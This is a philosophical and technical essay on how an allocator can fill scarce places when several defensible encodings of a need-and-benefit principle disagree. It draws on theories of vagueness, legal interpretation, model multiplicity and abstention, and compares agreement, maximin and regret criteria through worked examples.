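In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams defends a view, taken from the philosopher John Broome, that there is often no fact about the right weight in such conflicts. On this view, weights of 0 and 1 are definitely wrong because each ignores one of the two values, but between them there is a zone in which no weight is definitely right. If the zone for our principle runs from 0.5 to 0.7, it is indeterminate whether B or C should have the second place. But if it runs from 0.4 to 0.55, C beats B at every weight in the zone, so the principle settles the choice between them even though it doesn't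 settle the weight.

Ruth Chang, another philosopher, thinks that the options in such choices are *on a par*, a relation distinct from being better, worse or equal, and that this is different from indeterminacy. Williams reports that one of the features Chang finds in these choices is that a small improvement to one option doesn't resolve them. If B and C were exactly tied, raising B's benefit from 3 to 3.5 would put her ahead. With a zone from 0.5 to 0.7, the same increase only lowers the weight at which B overtakes C from 0.6 to about 0.58, which is still inside the zone, so the choice remains open.

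Broome's view can explain that feature, as the figures show, so Chang relies more on another. People who have settled on a weighting can still sensibly wonder whether it was the right one. Two people who choose differently seem to really disagree, and not just to have made different arbitrary choices. If there were no fact about the right weighting, it is hard to see what they would be disagreeing about.

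Williams replies that the same perplexity arises when its source is plainly indeterminacy. In one of his examples, Alpha is about to enter a machine that will disrupt her mind and body so much that there is no fact about whether Omega, the person who comes out, is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha a holiday now in return for hard labour by Omega later. This is a good bargain if Omega is Alpha, but otherwise Alpha is making someone else work for her holiday. A slightly better holiday would not make the choice easy, and Alpha could reasonably go on wondering whether she had done the right thing. This seems a good reply to the claim that the perplexity is a sign of parity, though it doesn't show that parity never occurs.

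On either view, the allocator can't use the principle alone to choose between B and C for the second place. If the two are on a par, a full understanding of the principle includes that fact but still doesn't give the allocator a way to choose.

### Whether a hidden boundary exists

Fine's paper also gives a general theory of unsettled cases, called *supervaluationism*. On this theory, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If the three encodings are the admissible ways of making our principle precise, it is true that A should get a place and false that E should. It is neither true nor false that B should get a place, but it is true that exactly one of B, C and D should get the second place, because that holds under each encoding.

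Fine argues that we need to allow "one of these three" to be true even when it isn't true of any particular one, because unsettled sentences can still be logically connected. If a blob is on the border between pink and red, "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both unsettled, but "the blob is pink and red" is plainly false. Similarly, someone with a benefit of 4 might be just as borderline as B, but that person must meet any bar that B meets.

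Supervaluationism doesn't support the argument from disagreement, because applying it here assumes the disputed premise that all three encodings are correct. Fine's admissible sharpenings are those compatible with what the words mean, but the set we treat as admissible may include a mistaken encoding or leave out a correct one. We can use the theory only to work out what follows if all three are correct.

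It is also hard to say exactly which sharpenings are admissible. B's case is open only if some admissible bars are at 3 or below and others are above 3. If the bars that fit "little good" run from 1 to 3, B passes them all. Whether a bar at 4 fits the words may itself be borderline, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Fine has since become dissatisfied with supervaluationism, and in work from 2020 he questions whether a single case can be borderline at all.

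*Epistemicism*, which Timothy Williamson defended in 1994, holds that vague words leave nothing open. On this view there is an exact amount of help at which "little good" stops applying, but people don't know what it is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Williamson's explanation, the boundary depends on how a great many speakers use the words, in a way as hard to trace as the causes of next month's weather. He also argues that a correct belief about a case right next to the boundary wouldn't count as knowledge, because the believer would have said the same if the boundary had been slightly further along and so was right only by luck.

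If epistemicism is right, then when two encodings disagree because of a vague word, at least one of them is incorrect, so their disagreement does not show that the principle is underdetermined.

Many people find it incredible that a hidden boundary fixes the exact moment at which someone becomes old. Epistemicists reply that denying such boundaries is worse. A one-day-old is a child, and if a single day could never make the difference between being a child and not being one, a 100-year-old would be a child too. Supervaluationists also reject that conclusion, but they have to say that some day ends childhood while denying that any particular day does.

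A hidden boundary for "little good" is even harder to believe in on a scale that a programme made up last year, although an epistemicist could say that usage determines an amount of help and the scale merely measures it. The allocator doesn't need to resolve this, because a boundary that nobody could ever find would not help to fill the second place. Nobody could settle the question by observation anyway, because both theories predict that informed people will hesitate over B.

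### Right answers in law

Lawyers have argued about the same question for decades. In *No Right Answer?* (1978), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom later sues to enforce it. Very few legislators had thought about Sunday contracts when they voted, and both they and the wider community are now evenly split on whether the statute covers such contracts. Dworkin maintains that there may well still be a right answer. People also disagree about whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, but nobody infers from this that there is no fact of the matter.

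*Objectivity and Truth* (Dworkin 1996) argues that someone who weighs the arguments about a moral question and finds none stronger than the others can say she is uncertain, but can't yet say that the question has no right answer, because that is a substantive claim that needs its own reason. Dworkin thinks such reasons sometimes exist. He judges Picasso a greater artist than Braque, but denies that Picasso was greater than Beethoven, less great, or exactly as great. His reason is that artists respond to the tradition they work in, so only rough comparisons across traditions make sense.

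This seems right, and it is an objection to inferring that the principle is underdetermined merely because we can't choose between the encodings. It also matters in practice, because someone who is uncertain about B has a reason to keep looking, while someone convinced that there is nothing to find will stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions physicists who stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as having no answer.

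It may be easier, though, to find a positive reason to think that a lay principle leaves a case unsettled than to find one to think that morality does. Dworkin holds that only a moral argument can show that a moral question has no right answer. But an encoding is supposed to capture what certain people's principle requires, and that depends largely on what those people think and would think. If they have no settled disposition about applicants like B, and nothing else they accept bears on her case, that is a fairly good reason to say their principle doesn't settle it. Fairness itself might still require giving B the place.

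Dworkin also argues that questions without right answers are rare in a mature legal system. This is much less reassuring about lay principles, because such a system has many statutes and past decisions that might favour one answer over another, whereas the principle applied to our five applicants is a single sentence.

The strongest official statement that right answers exist is the U.S. Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The decision ended the Chevron doctrine, under which American courts had for forty years accepted a government agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. According to the majority, every statute has "a single, best meaning", which judges must find using all the tools of interpretation, and no other reading is permissible. The majority said this even of statutes that are ambiguous because Congress never considered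 the question.

In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan gave examples of phrases that she thought Congress had left open to several reasonable readings. One law required agencies to reduce aircraft noise over the Grand Canyon enough to provide for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet". It didn't specify how much noise is compatible with natural quiet, how much of the park had to be quiet, or for how many hours a day. "Substantial restoration" is unclear in much the same way as "little good".

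The ruling is weak evidence that a lay principle has a single best encoding. The judges were deciding whether courts or agencies should resolve ambiguities, and a court has to decide a case even if the text doesn't settle it. Courts also share interpretive methods, and a final court can end the dispute. People who state a principle in a survey or a meeting haven't agreed on any such methods, and choosing methods for them could decide B's case without their having a say.

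In the same majority opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court accepts that some statutes, on their best reading, give an agency discretion, for example by using words like "appropriate" or "reasonable". Dworkin likewise separates discretion that the law grants, as when it allows a sentence of three to five years, from discretion that a judge has only because the law doesn't settle the case. People who say "little good" may expect whoever runs the programme to decide what counts as little. Their principle would then settle who decides about B, and each of the three encodings would be a permissible decision rather than a guess at a hidden answer.

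In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, to discuss training AI systems to follow stated principles. Razeghi argues that what a principle demands is determined only in relation to a particular case, and that how to apply it can remain open even when the principle itself is clear. On this view, deciding about B would be part of working out what the principle means.

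That may well describe how people come to understand their own principles. But if every application needs interpretation, A's does too, and nobody disagrees about A, so the general need for interpretation can't explain why B is contested. Razeghi also thinks some interpretations are unacceptable. Where annotators in the study by Buyl and colleagues went against a consensus of principles, Razeghi would say they had misread or ignored the text. In the terms used here, that is the interpreter's mistake, not a sign of underdetermination.

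### When the encodings agree

The argument from disagreement starts from the premise that if the principle settles a case, all correct encodings agree on it. Given that premise, encodings could also agree on cases the principle doesn't settle.

Specifiers may agree because they share an assumption. All three of our encodings use the same scores, which measure only the applicants' own need and benefit. Given those scores, E's exclusion is secure, because A, C and D each need a place more than E does and would benefit more from it. But suppose E is raising four young children who would also gain from a place. If the people who hold the principle meant "good" to include the good done to children, all three specifiers may have wrongly excluded E.

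People do take such effects into account when they allocate scarce treatment. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared how people and language models chose between two patients who needed the same kidney. When the patients differed only in how many dependants they had, most people chose the one with more, while some models consistently chose the one with fewer.

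Specifiers may also agree because the cases are easy. In one part of the study, some pairs contained a patient who was better on every attribute, and typically over 90% of people chose that patient, as did the models. When pairs forced a trade-off, most models often favoured the patient whom most people had rejected. Testing the models only on the easy pairs would not have revealed this disagreement.

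A single specifier who gives the same answer many times provides even less evidence. The researchers put a set of 14 choices to each model 60 times. Depending on the model, 0.2% to 6.2% of answers departed from the model's usual choice, while about 17% of people's answers went against the majority. That consistency is evidence about the model, but very weak evidence about whether the question has one answer. For example, one model was almost perfectly stable on He and colleagues' equality rule, but five models hardly ever agreed on it.

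### Observations that would separate the causes

A programme can investigate why its encodings disagree by going back to the people who hold the principle. It could put B's case to each of them separately, ask again a few weeks later, and then have several groups discuss it independently. Different causes of the disagreement would probably produce different patterns in the answers.

| Cause | The same people, asked twice | Separate groups, after discussion |
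|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Steady answers that differ from person to person | Members discover that they meant different things |
| Vagueness | Steady answers about very high and very low benefits, wavering about B | Groups pick different cut-offs |
| Silence, with no disposition either way | Wavering, or answers that depend on how the question is put | Groups reach different answers |
| Conflict between need and benefit | Wavering that continues if B's benefit rises slightly | Groups pick different weights |
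| An answer not yet given | The same steady answer from nearly everyone | Groups reach the same answer |
| A poor encoding | Steady rejection of one encoding's verdict on some other case | Groups reject the same encoding |

Each pattern has other possible explanations. People may repeat an answer because they remember giving it, or change it because they weren't paying attention. A few clear comparisons, such as A against D, would help identify careless answers. Dickerson and colleagues describe people's preferences in their contested kidney cases as unstable. They took these cases from a study by Boerstler and colleagues, who questioned 150 people over several sessions to see how stable their moral preferences were.

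Agreement after discussion is also hard to interpret if there is only one group, because its members may have followed the most confident speaker. This is the reason for having several groups. If five groups that had no contact with each other all decide to turn B away, the answer was probably implicit in what their members already believed. If three turn her away and two let her in, each group has probably made a decision that the principle left open.

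The programme could distinguish a vague bar from a conflict of values by varying B's need as well as her benefit. If people are as unsure about a benefit of 3 when her need is 10 as when it is 6, they are probably treating "little good" as a condition with an unclear edge that every recipient has to meet. If, as her need falls, they become surer that B should be refused, they are trading one value off against the other, as Average does.

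People can also report that they are undecided. In another part of the kidney study, Dickerson and colleagues repeated the 14 choices but added a third option, flipping a coin. People chose it far more often than any of the models did. The models hardly used it, even when the researchers reworded it as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". The models were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

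People may flip a coin for reasons other than their principles failing to settle the choice. Someone might flip because she thinks every patient deserves an equal chance, which is a definite principle, or because she doesn't want to be responsible for the outcome. If difficult trade-offs were the main reason for flipping, we would expect fewer flips on the nine of the 14 pairs that differed in only one respect, such as age, than on the other five, but the flips were spread fairly evenly across the choices. The participants also chose by their own values and weren't interpreting a principle they had all accepted.

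A programme could learn more by offering separate answers for "they have equal claims", "I can't tell what our principle requires", "I need to know more about them" and "I would rather not decide". If most people still couldn't tell what their principle required after learning all the facts and discussing the case, that would be the best available evidence that the principle doesn't settle B's case, although there could still be an answer that nobody has thought of.

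The programme would have to put these questions to people, because a language model may be a poor substitute even after training on human answers. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, who could choose to flip a coin. The models started to express indecision, but in more than 60% of the cases where they did, the person had made a choice. They also missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person was undecided.

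## Allocating only where the encodings agree

Going back to the people who hold a principle takes time, and a programme may have to fill its places before they answer. Under an agreement rule, the allocator acts only on what every admissible encoding supports. In the example, A gets a place, E doesn't, and the allocator does nothing yet about B, C and D. Encodings can agree on whether a person gets a place without agreeing on how people rank, or the reverse.

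The encodings have *selection agreement* about a person if they all select or all reject that person, and *ranking agreement* about a pair if they all score the same person higher. All three encodings select A, but they don't all rank A above B, because Low bar gives B a 10 and A a 9. All three reject E, but they don't all rank E below B, because High bar gives B a 0 and E a 3.

Selection agreement also depends on how many places there are:

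| Places | Selected by all three | Contested | Rejected by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B | C, D, E |
| 2 | A | B, C, D | E |
| 3 | A, D | B, C | E |
| 4 | A, C, D | B, E | Nobody |

Ranking agreement covers the same five consensus pairs in every row: A above C, D and E, and both C and D above E.

Sometimes ranking agreement is enough to settle who gets a place. With five applicants and two places, anyone whom every encoding ranks above three others must be in, and anyone whom every encoding ranks below two others must be out. A and E meet these conditions. But encodings can also select the same person without agreeing on the ranking of any pair. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy apply for two places, and one encoding ranks them Bob, Ann, Cy while the other ranks them Cy, Ann, Bob. Both select Ann. Selection agreement is enough for filling a fixed number of places today, but ranking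 agreement is more useful if a place might open up later or an applicant might withdraw.

### Acting on a partial ranking

Ranking agreement has an established counterpart in multi-criteria decision analysis, which helps people choose between options with several different merits. An analyst asks the decision-maker for a few comparisons and then considers every scoring function that reproduces them. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) calls these functions compatible. One option is *necessarily preferred* to another if it scores at least as high under all compatible functions, and *possibly preferred* if it does so under at least one. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024), following work by Greco and colleagues, explains how to find these relations by solving optimisation problems for each pair of options.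 If we treat our three encodings as the compatible functions, A is necessarily preferred to C, D and E, while A and B are each possibly preferred to the other.

With this method, one answer can settle more than one comparison. Suppose every admissible encoding is a weighted average of need and benefit. B, C and D tie when the weight on need is 0.6, and C ranks first of the three at lower weights and last at higher ones. If the people who hold the principle say they would choose someone like C over someone like D, only weights up to 0.6 fit their answer. At all of those weights C also scores at least as high as B, so the allocator doesn't need to ask how C compares with B.

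In *Reason and Justice*, Amartya Sen (2016) defends acting on partial rankings in ethics generally. He thinks it is enough to find a *maximal* option, one that no available option beats. Many people assume that reasoning about a choice is unfinished until it finds an *optimal* option, one at least as good as every other. In Sen's example, a man can prevent either the destruction of ancient Nineveh, with no deaths, or the killing of a thousand people somewhere else. He may be unable to rank the two disasters however long he thinks, but he can still be sure that losing Nineveh is less bad than losing the whole of Syria.

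Sen applies the same idea to groups. In a passage from *The Idea of Justice* quoted in a review in La Vie des idées, he points out that people with different complete rankings still share a partial one, the "intersection" of their rankings. For instance, Adam Smith, Condorcet and Mary Wollstonecraft all wanted to abolish slavery, and didn't need to agree on what a perfectly just society would look like. The reviewer doubts that such agreement is common, because it isn't clear why people who can't agree on principles of justice should agree on ending famines.

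This is less of a worry for encodings of a single principle, since they have all passed the same tests. One test requires them to match people's verdicts on clear cases, so they must all rank A above D. But this means some of their agreement comes from the tests themselves, which guarantee nothing about harder cases.

An advantage of the agreed part of an allocation is that nobody can object to it by appealing to another admissible encoding. If the allocator turns B away using High bar, B can reply that Low bar is just as defensible and would have given her a place. E has no such reply. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, make a similar point about models that rank people for scarce places. They call someone a *stable point* if every acceptable model gives the same decision, and they regard this as strong justification for the decision. They also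 suggest checking what share of places goes to people whom every model selects. If the share is very low, the organisation may need to think further about which model to use. In our example the share is one half.

### The empty place

The allocator must still decide what to do with the second place. If the agreement rule gives places only to people whom every encoding selects, that place stays empty.

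An empty place benefits nobody, so it scores 0 under every encoding. Giving the place to C would score 6, 7.5 and 6, and giving it to D would score 8, 7 and 8, so either is better than leaving it empty under all three encodings. (Giving it to B is better under Low bar and Average, and no worse under High bar.) An allocator who withholds the place therefore chooses an option that every admissible encoding ranks below giving it to C or D, which is what the agreement rule was supposed to prevent.

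Looking for agreement only about individuals is a mistake. If we compare whole allocations by adding up the scores of the people selected, selecting A alone gives a lower total than selecting A and C under every encoding. Three allocations are maximal in Sen's sense: A and B, A and C, and A and D. Every other way of filling the places has a lower total than one of these under all three encodings.

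Sen makes the same argument with the story of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't work out which was better. One of them may well have been better, but either was better than starving. He accepts that reasoning alone can't tell us which maximal option to take. Agreement between the encodings therefore narrows the choice to B, C and D, and the allocator needs some other way to choose among them.

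Leaving the place empty treats B, C and D equally, but only by giving all three nothing. The principle "help those in greatest need, but not where help does little good" gives no reason to prefer this kind of equality, though someone might value it because of a separate principle.

### Waiting and defaults

The argument against leaving a place empty is strongest when the good can't be kept. A donated kidney is wasted if nobody receives it within a day or so, and an unused night in a shelter bed can't be saved for later. But a programme that holds back a grant this month can still award it next month, so the choice is between helping C now and helping someone later, perhaps with a better idea of who it should be.

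Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on why the encodings disagree. Sen distinguishes *tentative* incompleteness, which more information or thought might remove, from *assertive* incompleteness, where finished reasoning leaves two options unranked. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) draws a related distinction for systems that can decline to make a prediction. Usually a system declines because it has too little evidence. But it can also decline when it has data on a large group of similar people who split almost evenly between the two outcomes, because that is enough evidence to rule out both "yes" and "no" as a prediction for the group.

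If the programme's founders have never discussed an applicant like B and will meet in two weeks, it may be worth holding the second place until then. If several groups have already discussed her and reached different answers, waiting another two weeks will probably achieve nothing. B may also suffer most from a delay, since she has the greatest need.

An agreement rule also relies on a default for when the encodings disagree. Suppose B held the second place last year, and the programme replaces people only when every encoding supports the change. She keeps it under Low bar, so she stays, just as if the programme had adopted Low bar. If D had held the place, the same procedure would have given High bar's result. Leaving things as they are decides who gets the place in these cases, though an allocator may think of it as neutral. Even an unspent grant may go back to a treasury, which then benefits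 from the disagreement.

A default that favours somebody can be justified if there is a good reason for it. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied predictions of reoffending in Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool since 2009. They built 78 scoring models with similar accuracy, all of which agreed about nearly 70% of the people released in 2019. Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score from any of the models, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant.

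This default reduces one kind of error but increases another. Singh and Castillo also trained models on the same data without searching for ones that treat groups more equally. On average, those models wrongly labelled 43.0% of the people who didn't reoffend as likely to do so, and missed 17.0% of those who did reoffend. The lowest-risk policy lowered the first figure to 27.8% but raised the second to 31.1%. The researchers acknowledge this trade-off with public safety, but think the punitive use of the scores is a reason to resolve doubts in the prisoner's favour.

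Our programme can't use that solution. Any number of prisoners can receive a low-risk label, but giving B, C and D the benefit of the doubt, along with A, would take four places, more than the programme has.

### Losing agreement by adding encodings

Adding an encoding can shrink the part on which all encodings agree or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it, so an allocator who looks harder for admissible encodings will usually find less agreement. With High bar alone, everything is agreed, including the ranking of all ten pairs of applicants. Adding Low bar reduces the agreed pairs to six, and both encodings select A and reject C and E. Adding Average reduces them to five and makes C a contested recipient.

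This rule gives a veto to anyone who specifies an encoding, because they can stop the programme from acting on A's case by getting just one encoding admitted that leaves A out. It also rewards carelessness, because a team that stops after finding two encodings will have more agreement to act on than a team that finds ten.

Not every measure of disagreement behaves this way. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) lists which measures never rise as the set of models gets smaller. The share of people whose outcome varies has this property, but *self-consistency*, the probability that two models drawn at random agree about a person, doesn't. B's self-consistency is one in three with our three encodings. Adding a bar at 6, which also turns B away, raises it to one in two, so she would look less contested even though Low bar still selects her.

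We could require a majority instead of unanimity. B, C and D each have the support of only one encoding, so none of them has a majority. Majority votes between pairs of applicants do give a complete ranking of A, D, C, B, E, so D would get the second place. But this result depends on how we count encodings. If we also admitted bars at 1 and 2, which rank these five applicants as Low bar does, B would come first, beating A, C and D by three votes to two and E by four to one.

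### Abstention in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar problem called *model multiplicity*, in which several models are about equally accurate overall but differ in other ways, such as what they predict about a particular person. Models that perform within a chosen margin of the best are called the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Ganesh and colleagues surveyed 80 papers on model multiplicity and found that just under half dealt explicitly with its consequences for responsible use. Ganesh and colleagues consider arbitrary decisions most worrying where people have no equivalent opportunity elsewhere. A rejected job applicant can usually try another employer, but a patient or a defendant often gets only one decision.

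The counterpart of the agreement rule is to make no prediction where models disagree. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, do this by training the same kind of model 101 times, each time on a different random resample of the training data. For each person, they count how many models predict each outcome. If *a* models say yes and *b* say no, with *n* models in total, self-consistency is

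1 − 2*ab* / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

The figure is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. In the main experiments, the system abstains if the figure is below 0.75, so it makes a prediction only when at least 87 of the 101 models agree.

With one common type of model, almost half of the people in a widely used dataset on reoffending fell below that threshold. For nearly a quarter, the models were split about evenly, so a prediction from any one of them was little better than a coin toss. On another dataset, used to predict whether people earn more than a certain income, single models were wrong about 17% of the time. The error rate was close to 40% for the people on whom the system abstained and 8% for the rest.

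A system that abstains less makes more mistakes. When Cooper and colleagues combined models into groups and then checked whether the groups agreed, the system abstained on fewer people, but its error rate was 14% for the people it decided on. Someone still has to decide the cases on which the system abstains, and the researchers suggest leaving them to a process that doesn't use machine learning.

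Language models show the same trade-off. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of four models from different families. On olympiad problems, 73.4% of the panel's answers were correct. All four models agreed on 53.4% of the problems, and 92.5% of those answers were correct. At least three agreed on 71.8% of the problems, and 88.8% of those answers were correct. But on two broader tests of knowledge and reasoning, even unanimous answers were correct only 77% and 70% of the time, because the models shared some errors.

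Shared errors matter more when places are scarce. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that an enormous number of allocations can be equally good. For example, 10 people can be chosen from 25 qualified people in over 3.2 million ways. They call this *allocation multiplicity*, and used data based on a hospital's patients to test how much of it equally good models reveal. In one set of simulations, a care programme had 250 places for 1,000 patients, about 320 of whom qualified because they would have at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year.

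The models gave about 88% of the places to qualified patients, so roughly 100 qualified patients missed out in any one allocation. Depending on how the researchers generated the models, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients got no place from any model. At the top of that range, nearly the same people missed out every time. All the equally good models also gave Black patients lower predictions than equally sick white patients. Unanimous rejection is therefore a weaker justification for denying someone a place than Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest, because the same fault in the data may have affected all the models.

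Watson-Daniels and colleagues' work is the closest parallel to rival encodings, because they vary what a model predicts as well as how it predicts it. For example, a housing tool in Allegheny County ranks homeless people by adding up three predictions: whether they will need inpatient mental health care, be booked into jail, or visit an emergency room at least four times. Other outcomes or weights might serve the same purpose equally well. Using hospital data from the same source as Jain and colleagues, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the choice of target could affect who got a place considerably more than the choice between near-optimal models for a single target.

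Even so, abstention has a justification in machine learning that it lacks for encodings. Two models that predict reoffending are estimating the same thing, so it makes sense to study when they will agree, as *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) does for models trained on separate samples from the same population. Researchers can also find out who reoffended and count the errors, which is how Cooper and colleagues could show that abstaining avoided mistakes. No outcome would show that Low bar was right about B. If she got the place and did very well, we would learn that her benefit score of 3 was too low, but not where the bar should have been.

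One criticism of these methods does apply to the agreement rule. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) objects that measures based on counting conflicting verdicts discard information about each model's confidence. The agreement rule likewise ignores the size of score differences. C scores half a point higher than D under Average but two points lower under both Low bar and High bar, and the rule treats this as a simple conflict.

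## Choosing the allocation that does tolerably well under every encoding

An allocator who considers how far apart the scores are, as well as where the encodings agree, might give the second place to D. D does fairly well under every encoding, even though Low bar ranks B above D and Average ranks C above D.

There are several ways to make "fairly well" exact. Write *sᵢ*(*x*) for the score that encoding *i* gives applicant *x*. A gets a place in any case, so let *mᵢ* be the highest score that encoding *i* gives anyone else. That is 10 for Low bar (B's score), 7.5 for Average (C's) and 8 for High bar (D's). The allocator could then use any of these criteria:

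- Best worst score: choose the applicant with the largest minᵢ *sᵢ*(*x*).
- Smallest worst regret: choose the applicant with the smallest maxᵢ (*mᵢ* − *sᵢ*(*x*)).
- Best worst ratio: choose the applicant with the largest minᵢ (*sᵢ*(*x*) / *mᵢ*).

In the strict sense, the *robust allocation* is the one whose lowest score across the encodings is highest. People often call this criterion maximin because it maximises a minimum. An allocation's *regret* under an encoding is the gap between its score and the best score any allocation achieves under that encoding. The ratio of the two scores expresses the same shortfall as a proportion.

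| Applicant | Low bar | Average | High bar | Worst score | Worst regret | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 7.5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0.8 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0.3 |

D wins on all three criteria, although it ranks first among the four only under High bar. Comparing whole allocations gives the same result. The total score of A and D never falls below 15.5, while the total falls to 15 for A and C and to 9 for A and B.

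### The worst encoding and the worst-off person

The word "maximin" also appears in debates about inequality, where it refers to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle. This principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Maximin over encodings concerns the least favourable encoding rather than the worst-off people. Rawls warned in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) that the maximin criterion of equity and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things".

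In the example, B has the greatest need, so someone who cared most about the worst-off person would probably give her the place. But maximin over encodings ranks her last, because she scores 0 under High bar.

Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, also notes that Rawls did not consider the rule for uncertainty a suitable guide in general, and calls it extremely risk-averse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, one of Rawls's conditions for using the rule is that only one option is acceptable. If people could live with the worst result of a second option, they face no grave risk, and it isn't rational to look only at worst cases. By that standard, the case for D depends on whether C would be tolerable. C scores 60% of the best available under Low bar and at least 75% under the other two, which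 many people would probably accept.

### A compromise that no encoding ranks first

A robust criterion can select someone whom no encoding ranks first outright. Suppose every admissible encoding is a weighted average of need and benefit, with a weight on need between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.5, B scores 6.5, C scores 7.5 and D scores 7. At 0.7, they score 7.9, 6.9 and 7.4. D comes second at every weight except 0.6, where all three tie. But D's regret never exceeds 0.5, while B's and C's both reach 1, and D also has the highest worst-case score and ratio.

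Giving the place to D resembles some choices that look right, though it may seem odd when every encoding ranks somebody else at least as high. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Susan, who is unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally. One of her options is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, another is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. MacAskill and his co-authors think she should take the third, although she is certain that it is slightly wrong.

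The compromise is much less attractive if the allocator can first ask the people who hold the principle whether they would choose B or C. Their answer shows which side of 0.6 the weight lies on. Choosing the person they name carries no regret at any weight on that side, so D is no longer the best choice, though it was the safest before they answered.

Some researchers have combined robust criteria with questions of this kind. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes a tool that asks people to choose between two policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients. The tool represents each policy as a list of attributes and models the value a person places on it as a weighted sum of those attributes. Each answer narrows the range of weights the person might have, with some allowance for error, and the tool selects questions to improve its final recommendation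 in the worst case. It then recommends the policy whose lowest value across the remaining weights is highest. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), which also covers worst regret, reports tests on data about services for homeless people. The researchers planned to use the method with officials who allocate housing in Los Angeles.

### How the scale and the admissible set affect the result

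D's win depends partly on how the specifiers wrote down their scores. Suppose the specifier of Average reports scores out of 100 instead of 10, so that C gets 75 and D gets 70. Average still selects the same people, but D's regret under Average rises from 0.5 to 5. C's worst regret is still 4, the gap between C and B under Low bar, so C now has the smallest worst regret.

Shrinking the scale can have a similar effect on the worst score. If Average runs from 0 to 5, C gets 3.75 and D gets 3.5. Those become their worst scores, so C wins.

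An allocator can't dismiss this by calling the rescaled rule a different encoding, because it gives the same verdicts as the original on every possible applicant. The tests for the admissible set don't help either, since none checks whether a one-point gap means as much under Average as under Low bar.

Multiplying all of an encoding's scores by a constant doesn't affect the worst ratio, but moving the zero does. If Average counted only points above 6.5, C would score 1 and D 0.5, so D's worst ratio would drop to 0.5, below C's 0.6. This is less of a problem in the example, because an empty place gives the scale a natural zero.

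Comparing ranks instead of scores avoids the problem of scale. Among the four remaining applicants, D never ranks below second, while C comes third under Low bar and B comes last under High bar. This seems the strongest reason for choosing D. But ranks leave out the size of the gaps, which was the reason for going beyond agreement.

Adding one encoding can also change the result. Suppose the new one scores people by their points of benefit above 5, which gives B 0, C 4, D 1 and E 0. D's worst ratio falls to 0.25, so C wins with 0.6. C also wins on worst score, though D still has the smallest worst regret, by 3 to 4.

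This encoding ignores need, so it should fail the test of fitting the words. But a specifier could multiply each person's points of benefit above 5 by their need, and give a score of 0 to anyone at or below 5. Need and benefit then both affect decisions, A ranks above D, and the specifier can give the same reason for the cutoff of 5 as for High bar. C scores 24 and D scores 8, so D's worst ratio is one third and C still wins. Adding this admissible encoding moves the place from D to C, although the applicants and the other three rules are unchanged.

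A single encoding can effectively rule someone out, as it can under the agreement rule. High bar gives B a score of 0, so her worst score and worst ratio are both 0, and both would still be 0 if a hundred other encodings ranked her first.

For the same reason, choosing the best worst score favors High bar over Low bar. Taking each applicant's lowest score across the three encodings creates a new rule, which gives 0 to anyone with a benefit below 5 and otherwise gives the lower of need and the average of need and benefit. The criterion therefore always applies the highest bar in the admissible set. People with great need and little to gain from a place will lose whenever any admissible encoding excludes them and someone else scores above 0 under every encoding.

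The criteria can also disagree with each other. If C and D withdrew, only B and E would be left to compete for the second place:

| Applicant | Low bar | Average | High bar | Worst score | Worst regret | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0.3 |

The worst-score and worst-ratio rules both select E, who needs a place far less than B and scores 7 points lower than her under Low bar. The worst-regret rule selects B, because she scores only 3 points lower than E under High bar. B seems the better choice here, which is a reason to prefer regret if the scores are comparable.

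Regret has its own weakness, however. It depends on who else applies, so an applicant can change who gets the place without getting it themselves. Suppose two encodings give X scores of 5 and 8, and Y scores of 7 and 5. X's worst regret is 2 and Y's is 3, so X gets the place. Then Z applies, with scores of 10 and 0. X's worst regret rises to 5 and Z's is 8, while Y's stays at 3, so Y gets the place instead.

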